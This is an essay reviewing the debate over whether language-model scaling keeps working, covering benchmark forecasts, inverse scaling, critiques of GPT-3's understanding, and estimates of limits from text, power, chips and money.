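In December 2020 Lukas Finnveden made the kind of predictions dxu had asked for. In *Extrapolating GPT-N Performance*, he plotted GPT-3's benchmark scores against loss and extended the trends. He thought GPT-3 had roughly continued the smaller models' trend, neither breaking nor accelerating it. The exceptions were arithmetic and unscrambling words, which he suspected were narrow tasks that become easy once a model has learned one trick.

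He estimated that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times as much compute. He would be somewhat surprised if 100 times as much were enough, and thought 100,000 to a million times as much would more likely than not be enough.

GPT-4 came out in 2023. OpenAI hasn't published its training compute, but outside estimates put it at about 70 times GPT-3's. Some of its scores were much better than Finnveden's estimate would suggest:

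| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | GPT-4, few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the best ending to a text) | 79.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC Challenge (school science questions) | 51.5% | 96.3% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 77.7% | 87.5% |
| DROP (reading comprehension with arithmetic) | 36.5 | 80.9 |

People score 95.6% on HellaSwag and 94% on WinoGrande, so GPT-4 had reached human level on HellaSwag but was still some way below it on WinoGrande. Finnveden was too cautious about some tests and about right on others. The DROP result counts more against nostalgebraist, because DROP was one of the six reading-comprehension tests and he had described results on at least five of them as nearly flat.

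However, besides using about 70 times the compute for GPT-4, OpenAI had changed the training data and methods, and some of these test questions had been on the web for years by then. The comparison shows that the flat curves of 2020 were a bad guide to what language models would soon do, but it can't show how much scores would have risen if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-3 without other changes.

### Tasks that got worse with size

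On a few tasks, scores fell as models got larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a contest that offered prizes for finding such tasks. In one of the eleven winning tasks, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to answer 3, because they had learned the usual value more thoroughly and it overrode the instruction. Other winning tasks led models to imitate common mistakes in their training text, to solve an easier problem than the one in the prompt, or to pick up the wrong rule from examples that were correct but misleading.

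The models gave the wrong answer because they had become better at predicting text, which is a different kind of failure from diminishing returns. This could have been a serious problem for scaling, since more compute would make it worse.

Most of the declines didn't last. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, tested the 11 tasks on PaLM, which had about five times as much training compute as the largest model in the contest. Only four still got steadily worse with size. On six, the scores fell and then recovered, perhaps because medium-sized models were capable enough to solve the easier problem instead of the intended one, and only larger models could ignore it. The four tasks that kept getting worse show that a lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers on every task.

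### Can loss predict a task score?

A smooth fall in loss doesn't settle arguments about noisy graphs of test scores, because research suggests that it only sometimes translates into predictable scores. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that scores followed a predictable trend only 39% of the time. Small changes to an experiment, such as using different text to measure the loss, could change the trend completely.

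Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more optimistic. They predicted scores on several popular benchmarks directly from training compute, without using the loss. A simple power law fitted well for models with up to 17 billion parameters, as long as the ratio of training text to parameters stayed fixed.

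The two results can be reconciled. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe constant and chose benchmarks on which models were already making progress, while Lourie and colleagues took the tasks and setups as they found them. GPT-3's eight models came from a single recipe, so their scores should have been easier to forecast, and many of their curves were fairly smooth. But a forecast from the seven smaller models would have been far off on three-digit addition, where the best of those seven scored 8.4%.

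## Are there abilities that scale cannot supply?

Benchmark curves show how fast a model is improving at something it can already partly do, but some critics argued that no amount of text prediction would ever produce certain abilities, such as knowing what words refer to or reasoning about an unfamiliar situation. If they were right, a model's loss could fall exactly as its scaling law predicts without the model ever gaining these abilities.

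### Grape juice and a table saw

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made the best-known case of this kind three months after GPT-3 appeared. They argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) that the model learns "correlations between words, and nothing more", and that more data makes the text more fluent but "does not make for trustworthy intelligence".

OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran their tests. Most were openings of little stories for GPT-3 to continue:

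- You absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice to your cranberry juice. You have a cold and can't smell it, and you drink it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead."
- You want to move a dining table through a doorway that is too narrow. In GPT-3's continuation, you cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half.
- A lawyer due in court finds a stain on his suit pants, but he has a clean and stylish bathing suit. In GPT-3's continuation, he wears it to court.

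They published all 157 results in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They had designed the prompts to be difficult and thrown out any that AI Dungeon, a game built on GPT-3, handled well, so they call the totals "essentially meaningless". Luck also affected the results. With different settings for choosing the next token, GPT-3 sensibly solved the table problem by taking the table apart. When the teaspoon contained bleach, one of GPT-3's two continuations correctly had the drinker hospitalized.

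The tests show that GPT-3 was unreliable, which was the main point, but they can't show how often it failed. Marcus and Davis found that GPT-3 answered the grape juice question correctly when they reworded it as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, but they argued that nobody can know in advance which wording will work.

It is less clear whether the failures reveal a lack of understanding. The grape juice prompt reads like the start of a story about a poisoning, and a good predictor of stories might predict a death even if it had learned that grape juice is harmless. Nostalgebraist made the general point in 2021 that a language model learns to guess how a text continues, and much text is written by people who are mistaken or making things up. This is a plausible explanation for the grape juice failure, but it does little to explain the table saw failure.

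The article also mistakes a hundredfold increase in parameters for one in data when it says that "a hundred times more input data" had helped only a bit. GPT-3 was trained on about eleven times as much text as GPT-2, by the article's own figure of 450 gigabytes. The Chinchilla results later showed that this was far too little text for a model of its size, so GPT-3 was a poor test of what more data could do.

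Giving the same prompts to a newer model cannot settle the matter either, because the prompts have been public since August 2020. A blog post, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), describes how GPT-3 had once explained a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets with inventive nonsense about corn, krill and North Korean cell phones. When asked again, it gave the same sensible answer every time, that there was no known reason. The post's title hints at a suspicion that OpenAI had been correcting answers that made the model look bad.

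### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, made an argument that doesn't depend on how any particular model performs. Their 2020 paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), distinguishes form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey with it, which is usually something outside language. Understanding an expression means working out that intention. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on text has no access to the intentions behind it, so it can't learn how expressions relate to them, however much text it is given.

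"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean, and illustrates this with a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It handles small talk easily. When the other person describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, it can only say something like "Cool idea, great job!" When she asks how to defend herself from a bear with some sticks, it can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

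Bender and Koller also imagine a model that has read all the Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub but has never seen a program run. They think it would be absurd to expect this model to work out what a program outputs. Colleagues pointed out that real Java code includes unit tests, short checks that state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a model could conceivably learn meaning from these tests, but only if a developer equips it to recognize and interpret them.

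I think this concession is larger than they acknowledge. A model predicting the next token of a unit test has to predict the expected output, and one way to do that is to work it out. The model doesn't need to be told what a unit test is. The web is full of similar material, such as recipes with descriptions of the result, or exam questions with answers. This text wouldn't let the octopus see a coconut, but it does connect words to much of what happens in the world.

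They also made a prediction that failed almost immediately. They had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text. GPT-3 was a pure language model, and with solved examples in the prompt it could usually add three-digit numbers. This is the clearest case in the dispute of a larger model having an ability that critics had ruled out in principle.

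Bender and Koller have a possible reply. They suggest that a cue such as "tl;dr" may count as a signal beyond pure form when a researcher uses it to stand for a task, and they could say the same of solved examples in a prompt. They argue similarly about translation. If a model that had never seen a translated sentence could translate as well as one trained on translations, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, or it might mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. These replies protect the principle, but they leave it ruling out very little that anyone could observe.

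Bender and Koller argue that their octopus, which learns language only by intercepting messages between two people, must eventually fail to pass as a person. People always have new things to say, so it would "need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This argument assumes that memorizing is the only alternative to learning meaning from the world.

### What remains after spelling and grammar

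Gwern challenges this assumption by arguing that "the last bits are deepest." Gwern estimates that humans predict English at about 0.7 bits per character and that the models of 2020 were more than 0.4 bits worse. The errors in that gap include predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer and failing to follow a dinner at which a dozen guests are scheming against each other. To remove them, a model has to represent causes, logic and what people are thinking, because nothing simpler predicts the text.

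Gwern also explains why larger networks should eventually learn general procedures instead of memorizing. A network could probably store tens of thousands of separate sums in the space needed to represent a general procedure for addition, so memorizing takes less space when there is little training text. But the web contains far more sums than that, and past some point the procedure takes less space than the list. On this account, a small or briefly trained model will resemble the octopus, and a larger one trained on more text may not.

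Bender and Koller say that a system trained only on text will never match a person in every conversation. Gwern says that a system that did match a person would have to understand. These claims could both be true, but Bender and Koller disagree with Gwern about whether training can produce such a system.

Gwern had serious doubts that scale could supply every ability. A larger model might spend its extra capacity on facts and surface details. Learning logic from prediction might also take "more text than exists", because logic improves predictions so little. Gwern estimated that keeping track of who is alive lowers the average loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Another possibility was that the architecture could not handle abstraction at all.

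GPT-3's performance overcame these doubts for Gwern, but it did not persuade nostalgebraist.

### Dumbledore dies and comes back

Nostalgebraist used the same kind of mistake to argue the opposite. He quotes a summary of the sixth Harry Potter film in which GPT-3 has Bellatrix kill the headmaster, Dumbledore. Harry later wakes up to find Dumbledore in the hospital wing, and the text then turns into a cheerful film review. Gwern expected further scaling to remove such errors, but Nostalgebraist thought it only made them rarer. In his view, larger models write sensibly for longer, "and then they fall, and they fall exactly as hard". He predicted that with GPT-4, Dumbledore would still die and return, but "a little less often".

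That was a safe prediction, since one such text among millions would confirm it. His claim that future models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 wasn't already was riskier. His evidence was mostly his experience with his Tumblr bot, which had written more than 80,000 posts. As he moved it up from a model with 774 million parameters to one with 6.1 billion, it made sense for longer on average, but he couldn't name anything new it had learned to do.

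In the comments, the blogger janus replied that making fewer mistakes can amount to a new ability, for the same reason that scores jump when every token has to be right. On a 100-token task, a model that gets each token right 90% of the time succeeds in about one attempt in 38,000. At 99.9%, it succeeds in about 90% of attempts.

Nostalgebraist hadn't considered this argument before. He pointed out that ordinary writing is also a long chain of tokens but improves smoothly with model size, partly because an odd word rarely ruins a paragraph. That seems right, but it suggests that his experience with his Tumblr bot would mislead him about proofs and computer programs, where one wrong step often ruins the result. Small improvements that he could hardly see in the bot's posts might matter enormously there.

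In an experiment by janus, GPT-3 sorted lists of five whole numbers correctly 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English, 50% with ten examples, and 76% with no examples but a prompt laid out like Python documentation. Janus concluded that GPT-3 had learned to sort but could not always access the skill. Nostalgebraist, who had a theory that the models were doing "compressed memorization", suspected that GPT-3 had no sorting procedure, only a blurred average of many programming tutorials with short lists in them. He thought a real skill would be as dependable as the model's English grammar.

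He also thought GPT-3 lacked a way to judge its own arguments. When he reasons, he lets a stream of plausible argument run for a while, then judges it and usually throws it out. GPT-3 had no such step, and every token it produced became part of the text it had to continue. He guessed that a language model might do better as part of a larger system that did the judging. That system would be a new technique, which increasing the model's size would not supply.

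### Arithmetic with altered rules

Sorting and ordinary addition can't separate the two theories, because the web has many examples of both. For this reason, nostalgebraist proposed in 2020 that GPT-3 be tested on "fake arithmetics". Suppose the prompt contains the examples 3 @ 7 = 11 and 4 @ 4 = 9, followed by the problem 2 @ 7. The rule is to add the numbers and then add one, so the answer is 10. A model that has only learned ordinary sums will tend to answer 9.

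He expected a general reasoner to score about as well as it does on real arithmetic, and its errors to depend on how complicated the rule is rather than on how closely the rule resembles real arithmetic. The second condition makes the test much better, because a drop in the score alone proves little, as dxu's objection about people had shown.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues ran a broad set of such tests, changing an assumption in each of 11 kinds of task. One task was addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. There, 27 + 62 makes 100, because seven plus two is nine, so you write 0 and carry 1, and two plus six plus the carried 1 is nine again. Reciting the base-10 answer would give 89. GPT-4 and the other models showed some ability on the altered tasks, but they did consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary versions. Neither theory was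 wholly right, since the models had learned something more general than a list of answers but still relied heavily on familiarity.

Size doesn't automatically cure this, as the redefined π in the inverse-scaling contest showed.

*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* (2022) makes a related argument that transformers work mainly by interpolation, filling the gaps between examples they have seen. A network trained on points from part of the curve *y* = *x*² can match that part closely and still go badly wrong beyond it, because it never finds the rule. The post asks whether a larger GPT could read about pendulums and discover, as Galileo did, that the period depends on the length and not on the weight. The writer had "a hard time believing that it would", and noted that GPT-3 had scored only 35% on conceptual physics questions, where guessing scores 25%.

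One commenter objected that no training set comes close to covering all possible inputs, so a network can't be interpolating between training examples in any simple sense. If it interpolates within some abstract representation it has learned, it isn't clear that this limits the network much.

### Games without instructions

The strongest recent evidence on unfamiliar rules comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players must experiment to learn what the controls do and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. The games test more than made-up arithmetic does, because an arithmetic prompt states the problem. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the games, had members of the public try them and confirmed that people can solve them all.

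In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms the figure but gives 62.7% as the best score on its standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The 99.9% came from a setup that uses OpenAI's own features for long tasks, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories.

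| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the one that counts. That score is the right one for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, but I think the higher one is more informative about whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules at all. Better memory could not have raised the score to nearly 100% if the model had been unable to find the rules, so most of the shortfall on the standard setup seems to come from losing track of earlier work.

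Astra also learned quickly. With its memory features on and effort set to maximum, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The benchmark's makers had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could finish the games. In its notes, Astra made up a shorthand for the moving parts of one game, with lines such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". By November, ARC Prize's *Results* also listed scores above 97% for models from Google and Anthropic.

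These results are very hard to reconcile with the view that such systems only stitch together text they have seen. Along with progress in mathematics, they are also strong evidence against nostalgebraist's forecast that little would come of language models' abstract reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, and has helped solve long-standing open problems.

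Marcus and Davis's complaint about trust has held up better. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's launch post gives Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, so Astra still sometimes states false things as fact. The games are also a small world with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

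Astra's success refutes the claim that language models, in the everyday sense, can't reason about unfamiliar rules, but it doesn't show that scale alone is enough. OpenAI credits Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and GPT-3 had only the pretraining. Astra also isn't a language model by Bender and Koller's definition, because it learned from more than predicting text. A fair test of scale alone would give altered-rule problems to a series of models that differ only in size and were trained only to predict text. OpenAI had such a series in 2020 but tested it on ordinary addition.

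## Will data, computing power or money run out?

A LessWrong commenter argued in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* that a shortage of compute or text would not disprove the scaling laws, but that the laws would fail for practical purposes once nobody could use them to make models better. The commenter expected compute to keep growing for several years, but thought there was plausibly already too little text for the compute available in 2026.

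Running out of text became the main worry after the Chinchilla results, because they implied that every hundredfold increase in compute needs about ten times as much text. Nostalgebraist argued in 2022 that good training text would soon be the bottleneck. A year later Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, estimated a 10% chance that scaling would stall for lack of data.

### How much text is there?

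The best-known estimate of how much text is available comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024). They start with Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. At an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token, that gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they get a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from the number of pages, which could be from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

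Much of this text is low quality. Villalobos and colleagues judged that, after removing duplicates, developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without making their models worse. But developers can train a model on the same text several times, which the researchers treated as equivalent to having three to five times as much text. The two adjustments roughly cancel, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

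The largest known training sets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, a set of 10 trillion tokens would grow to 400 trillion in a little over four years. The full forecast has training sets reaching that size between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Training a model on 400 trillion tokens, with compute divided in the Chinchilla proportions, would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, or 160,000 times as many as GPT-3. The date comes about a year earlier if developers train smaller models on more text than those proportions call for, as many do because small models are cheaper to run.

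The forecast has already changed once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cites the original version as predicting that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. The revised version covers web text as a whole, partly because newer experiments had shown that carefully filtered web pages can be better for training than hand-picked collections. The amount of usable text is not fixed, because it depends on the methods for cleaning it.

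Villalobos and colleagues estimate that, outside the public web, social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, but using them would seriously breach privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They also calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion new words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. They dismissed this as uneconomical, and it probably still is, but the AI industry now spends more than that each year on chips and buildings.

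### Repeating the same text

OpenAI already repeated text when it trained GPT-3, going through Wikipedia 3.4 times. Muennighoff and colleagues measured how much repetition hurts performance by training more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on text repeated up to 1,500 times. Their largest model, trained on four passes through the same 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained on 178 billion different tokens.

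They fitted a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of times the model reads them again after the first pass. The formula gives these values:

| Passes through the text | Worth in fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times the original |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
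| Unlimited | 16 times |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training on four times as much unique text, but after about 16 passes, more repetition adds little. The stock of 400 trillion tokens already includes some repetition, so multiplying it by the number of passes would count that repetition twice.

Later work is less encouraging about heavy repetition. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that a second pass is worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text, but that at the usual ratio of text to parameters, repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after about four or five passes. With a fixed collection of text, the best number of passes fell as models grew, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

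They also found that past a certain point, extra compute makes the model worse, whether the developer uses it for more passes over the data or more parameters. The formula above can't represent this, because it never gives a repeated token a negative value. For anyone who can't get more text, this is a much harder limit than diminishing returns. But the models in these experiments were tiny by current standards, and the training recipe stayed fixed.

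### Text written by models

OpenAI's systems reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The volume of such synthetic data does not show whether a new model would learn anything from it.

The main danger of training models on the output of earlier models is model collapse, in which the text becomes more uniform and less realistic with each generation. Rare facts and unusual styles disappear first. For example, suppose a phrase appears in one sentence in a million, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a million sentences. There is a 37% chance that the phrase appears in none of them. If it is missing, a new model trained only on those sentences cannot learn it, and neither can its successors.

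That example assumes that developers throw away the human text. In the research that Villalobos and colleagues review, mixing in human text or making the synthetic text more varied reduces the problem. Collapse is therefore a good reason not to train only on a model's own output, but it counts little against using synthetic text as a supplement. However, the open web now contains a lot of unlabeled machine-written text, which makes the mixture harder to control.

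Synthetic data works best where a program can check it. If a model solves a type of problem 20% of the time, it has an 89% chance of at least one correct solution in ten independent attempts. A checker can keep only the correct solutions, so the next model learns from better work than its predecessor usually produced. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games from self-play alone, and its AlphaGeometry learned entirely from synthetic attempts at geometry problems. It is less clear how to check an essay or a legal argument, and if the checker is faulty, the model will learn the errors it lets through.

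Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that tracks computing and AI, and several of its researchers worked on the text estimate. Its *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) calculates that generating a good synthetic training set might take about as much compute as training on it, which would double the total. Training compute has recently doubled about every five months, so this would be a small setback. Epoch called the calculation very speculative because nobody had yet shown the method working for pretraining a leading model.

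### Power, chips and delays

The same analysis asked how large a training run could be by 2030. It assumed that one company could obtain only part of the available chips and electricity, and reached these ranges:

| Constraint | Largest possible run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
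| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible. That is about 10,000 times as many operations as it estimated for GPT-4 and 650,000 times as many as for GPT-3. It expected power to be the first limit on larger runs and chips the second.

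The power needed for training rises more slowly than the compute. Meta's Llama 3.1, which Epoch used as its starting point, took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations and drew 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times larger. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, simpler arithmetic with 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. With these changes, the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 gigawatts. All the data centers in the United States were using about 20 gigawatts at the time. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but new transmission lines take about ten years, and the average wait to connect a plant to the grid had reached five.

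The bottlenecks in chip production were fast memory and the process of packaging it with the processor. The last row of the table reflects a limit on how quickly a model can be trained. A training run handles text in batches, and each batch has to pass through every layer of the network before the parameters can change and the next batch can start. More chips allow larger batches, but beyond a certain size larger batches help very little, so adding hardware can't shorten a run below a minimum length.

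The range for data is by far the widest. Epoch's central guess was that the world's images and video would add about 400 trillion tokens, as much as all the usable text. Villalobos and colleagues had thought these stocks were too small to prevent a shortage. Both estimates depend on how many tokens an image counts as, which Epoch put at anywhere from 2 to 290. It is also not known how much training on a trillion seconds of video would improve a model's reasoning about text.

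Since 2024, power supply has grown faster than this analysis assumed. Epoch had estimated that the best-supplied company might be able to use 8 gigawatts for one training run in 2030. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's total capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects to pass 10 in 2027. Training would get only part of that, since experiments and customers also need power. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reported that the record for power at a single site had been doubling every ten months. A later overview, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, still finds that the trends can continue to 2030. It lists a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

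### What training costs now

Companies rarely publish what their models cost, so most of the figures in this comparison are estimates.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | Most Claude models of 2026 | Grok 4 (2025), the largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3.1 × 10²³ | under 10²⁶ | about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Relative to GPT-3 | 1 | under 320 | about 1,600 |
| Cost of compute | about $5 million | under about $120 million | about $600 million |

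OpenAI published GPT-3's compute, and Jones and Gwern estimated its cost. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper, disclosed the limit for Claude in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). That limit covers most of the year's models, but a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that the largest ones could have used more. Epoch AI estimated the figure for Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

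The two newer costs are rough estimates based on the price of renting chips. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when it had on average the equivalent of about a million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. That is about $1.75 per chip-hour. Llama 3.1 needed 16,000 H100s for 72 days, so 10²⁶ operations at the same efficiency would take 69 million chip-hours, or about $120 million. The true figures could easily be half or double these estimates, which leave out salaries, experiments and failed runs.

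By these figures, the cost of an operation has fallen by a factor of about 13 since GPT-3. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would have cost more than $3 trillion at 2020 prices and would cost about $240 billion at 2025 prices.

A single training run is now a small part of a leading company's budget. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. One run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about 1% of that quarter's spending. Existing hardware could also handle a somewhat larger run. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, describes a site that could do almost as much computation each month as Grok 4's training took in total.

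The 2020 argument that money would limit scaling underestimated how much companies would spend. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At 2020 prices, that would pay for a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-3's, though the money covers all of the company's computing, not just one model.

### How many more tenfold increases?

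Epoch estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. If Epoch's overall limit of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is taken as the limit for power, training compute could grow 400-fold from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations in July 2025 before reaching it. At fivefold growth a year, that would take about 3.7 years.

| Constraint | Limit, in operations | Tenfold increases left | Trend reaches it |
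|---|---|---|---|
| Public human text | 5 × 10²⁸ | 2.0 | mid-2028 |
| Power | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2.6 | spring 2029 |
| Chips (median estimate) | 9 × 10²⁹ | 3.3 | early 2030 |
| Delays (low estimate) | 3 × 10³⁰ | 3.8 | late 2030 |

The limits on power and chips are forecasts for 2030, so they would probably be slightly lower if training compute reached them sooner. Epoch's range for power across many sites allows between 1.6 and 3.6 tenfold increases in training compute. At the Chinchilla proportions, a run at the power limit would need about 800 trillion tokens, twice the usable stock of human text, so which constraint comes first also depends on data other than text.

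Training compute can probably grow tenfold two or three more times, compared with 3.2 tenfold increases between GPT-3 and Grok 4. If the Chinchilla formula still held at that size, another 2.6 tenfold increases would remove about 60% of the remaining loss above the formula's minimum.

Reaching a limit would slow the growth of compute rather than end it. If the supply of electricity stopped growing, the yearly improvement of about 40% in the energy efficiency of chips would still allow a tenfold increase in compute every seven years. Growth from longer training runs may be closer to its end. Epoch AI found that longer runs had provided about a third of the increase in compute since 2018, but a company gains little from a run so long that its methods are out of date when it finishes.

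Money may run out before data or computing power does. In May 2026, Epoch's Josh You also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had been expanding faster than the world's supply of AI chips by taking a larger share of it. Together they had 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. If they kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's supply tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

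Keeping up fourfold growth would then require total spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. Three doublings would bring it close to 8%. You thinks spending could rise that far, and the present rate of growth continue, only if AI itself dramatically speeds up economic growth. He doesn't expect growth in computing power to stop suddenly in 2029, since companies can keep adding chips on a flat budget.

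### Do better methods answer the objection?

The usual reply, for which there is good evidence, is that developers will find ways to use less of whatever is scarce. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, and 8-bit arithmetic reduces the power needed. Developers can also get more from limited text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues found in *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute* that models trained repeatedly on a fixed collection of text do much better with 30 times the standard weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that discourages memorizing. With this change, performance in their experiments kept improving as models got larger, instead of starting to decline. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion models, which learn to fill in missing tokens throughout a text instead of always predicting the next one, get more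 out of repeated text than GPT-style models do.

A critic can answer that if the text runs out and only a better way of learning from it keeps the loss falling, then new ideas were needed. According to nostalgebraist, enthusiasts had expected loss to keep falling without them.

The concession is real, but its size depends on which input is running out. Building power stations, raising money and training on the same text four times require no new learning technique. Weight decay is decades old, so Kim and colleagues changed a setting more than they invented a method. Diffusion models and large-scale training on checked synthetic data are new techniques by any ordinary standard, but they are also general methods that turn extra compute into better models, the kind Sutton recommends in his essay.

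The critic's answer weakens forecasts more than it weakens the scaling hypothesis. A developer who expects to buy ten times the compute can estimate the resulting loss from a fitted curve. No comparable curve exists for inventions, so a forecast that relies on them to make up for a shortage of text is less certain than one that relies on buying more of the same inputs.

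## Have gains from pretraining slowed since GPT-3?

At OpenAI, gains from pretraining slowed for almost three years and then sped up. Figures the company published in November 2026 show that loss fell little between GPT-4, in early 2023, and the models of late 2025, and then fell steeply. People had been arguing about a slowdown since 2024, but without these figures they relied mostly on anonymous reports and on how the newest model felt to use.

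### GPT-4 stayed on the curve

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept the model's size, training text and compute secret, but its technical report showed that a curve fitted to the losses of smaller models accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on code from OpenAI's own codebase. The smaller models were trained in the same way, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

So at about 70 times GPT-3's compute, the scaling law still held. Ability also clearly improved. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom tenth. OpenAI found that training on human feedback had little effect on exam results, so most of this improvement seems to have come from pretraining.

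### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI employees had tried the company's next large model, code-named Orion, and found it a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Bloomberg published a similar account a few days later, adding that a new version of Gemini had fallen short of Google's hopes and that Anthropic's largest Claude 3.5 model beat its predecessor by less than its size and cost seemed to warrant.

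Both outlets relied on unnamed sources, and neither reported a loss or the amount of training compute. Without those numbers, readers couldn't tell whether the results departed from the scaling law, which would have been important news, or showed the diminishing returns that the law had predicted.

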